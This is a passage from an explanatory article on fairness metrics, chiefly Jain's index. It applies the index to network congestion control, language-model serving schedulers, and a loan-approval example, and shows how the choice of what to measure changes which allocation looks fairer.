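*Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (Arun, 2022) notes that an algorithm outside the class covered by the theorem might avoid starvation, and that the network itself can enforce sharing by keeping separate queues. *FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presented the first algorithm with a proven limit on unfairness when delays vary unpredictably. Connections use the shared signals only to work out how many connections there are, and each estimates the link's capacity separately. *Contracts*, by the same researchers, shows that the choice of signal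 determines how robust an algorithm is to errors. Under the older algorithm Reno, for instance, the rate is proportional to 1/√(loss rate), so a connection that observes four times as much packet loss as another gets half the speed.

### Sharing a language model

Companies that run language models face a similar problem when many customers share the same processors. The models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A server works on a batch of requests at once. Researchers still commonly use Jain's index to measure fairness here, but they apply it to different lists of values.

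*Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) applies Jain's index to the rate of service that each client receives. Clients who receive equal service may require different amounts of work, because the server can reuse stored work when prompts begin with the same text. If two clients each receive 1,000 tokens a second, but the server computes all of the first client's tokens and only 200 of the second's, the index is 1 for service received and 0.69 for work done. The proposed scheduler favours requests that can reuse stored work. It performs up to 2.87 times as well as an earlier fair scheduler, but makes service slightly less equal.

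*Equinox* (2025) applies Jain's index to each client's fairness score and also reports the absolute difference in the weighted tokens clients have received. A relative measure can improve as totals grow even if the absolute difference stays the same. If two clients have received 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, Jain's index is 0.9. Once they have received 101,000 and 102,000, it is 0.99998, although the gap is still 1,000. A relative measure of running totals therefore approaches its value for perfect fairness under any scheduler that keeps the gap bounded.

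In *FREESH* (2025), the "clients" are four groups of requests sorted by answer length. The index compares how many tokens each group receives on time, so it does not measure how individual customers are treated. Using raw token counts would also lower the index even when service is perfect. If every request finished on time and the groups' answers averaged 50, 100, 200 and 650 tokens, the index would be 0.53.

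*Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) limits how far requests in the same batch can differ in the resources they use, instead of using an index. It measures resource use by how much of the answer is complete or how much memory the request occupies. The scheduler then maximises throughput within that limit. The limit protects every request in the batch, whereas an average can look acceptable even when one request is badly served.

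### What the allocation lists

Jain's index satisfies the transfer principle, scale invariance, replication invariance, continuity and subgroup consistency for all these lists, so the axioms don't determine which list to use. Suppose one user of a language model gets ten answers of 100 tokens each, and another gets one answer of 1,000 tokens. The server keeps each token of an answer in memory until the answer is finished, so an answer of L tokens uses roughly L²/2 units of memory over time.

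| The allocation lists | First user | Second user | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Memory over time | 50,000 | 500,000 | 0.60 |

The first user gets far more answers and the second gets far more memory, yet the index is the same. A company that charges by the token might consider the split perfectly fair, but an operator short of memory would not.

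Measuring speed instead of delay can reverse a fairness comparison. If three users wait (1, 1, 4) seconds under one scheduler and (1, 4, 4) under another, Jain's index for the delays is 0.67 under the first and 0.82 under the second, so the second looks fairer. The corresponding speeds are (1, 1, ¼) and (1, ¼, ¼), and their indices are 0.82 and 0.67, so the first looks fairer.

In the loan example, which policy ranks as fairer depends on whose interests the benefits reflect. Benefits of 0, 1 and 2 reflect the interests of applicants, who want approval, and under them approving all 100 applicants scored as fairer than rejecting them all. Speicher and colleagues also describe benefits of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error, which suit a lender or a court that cares only about accuracy. Rejecting everyone then still scores 0.056, but approving everyone scores 4.5, so rejection ranks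 as fairer. Before anyone compares the two policies, the lender, the applicants or a regulator has to decide which benefits to count.
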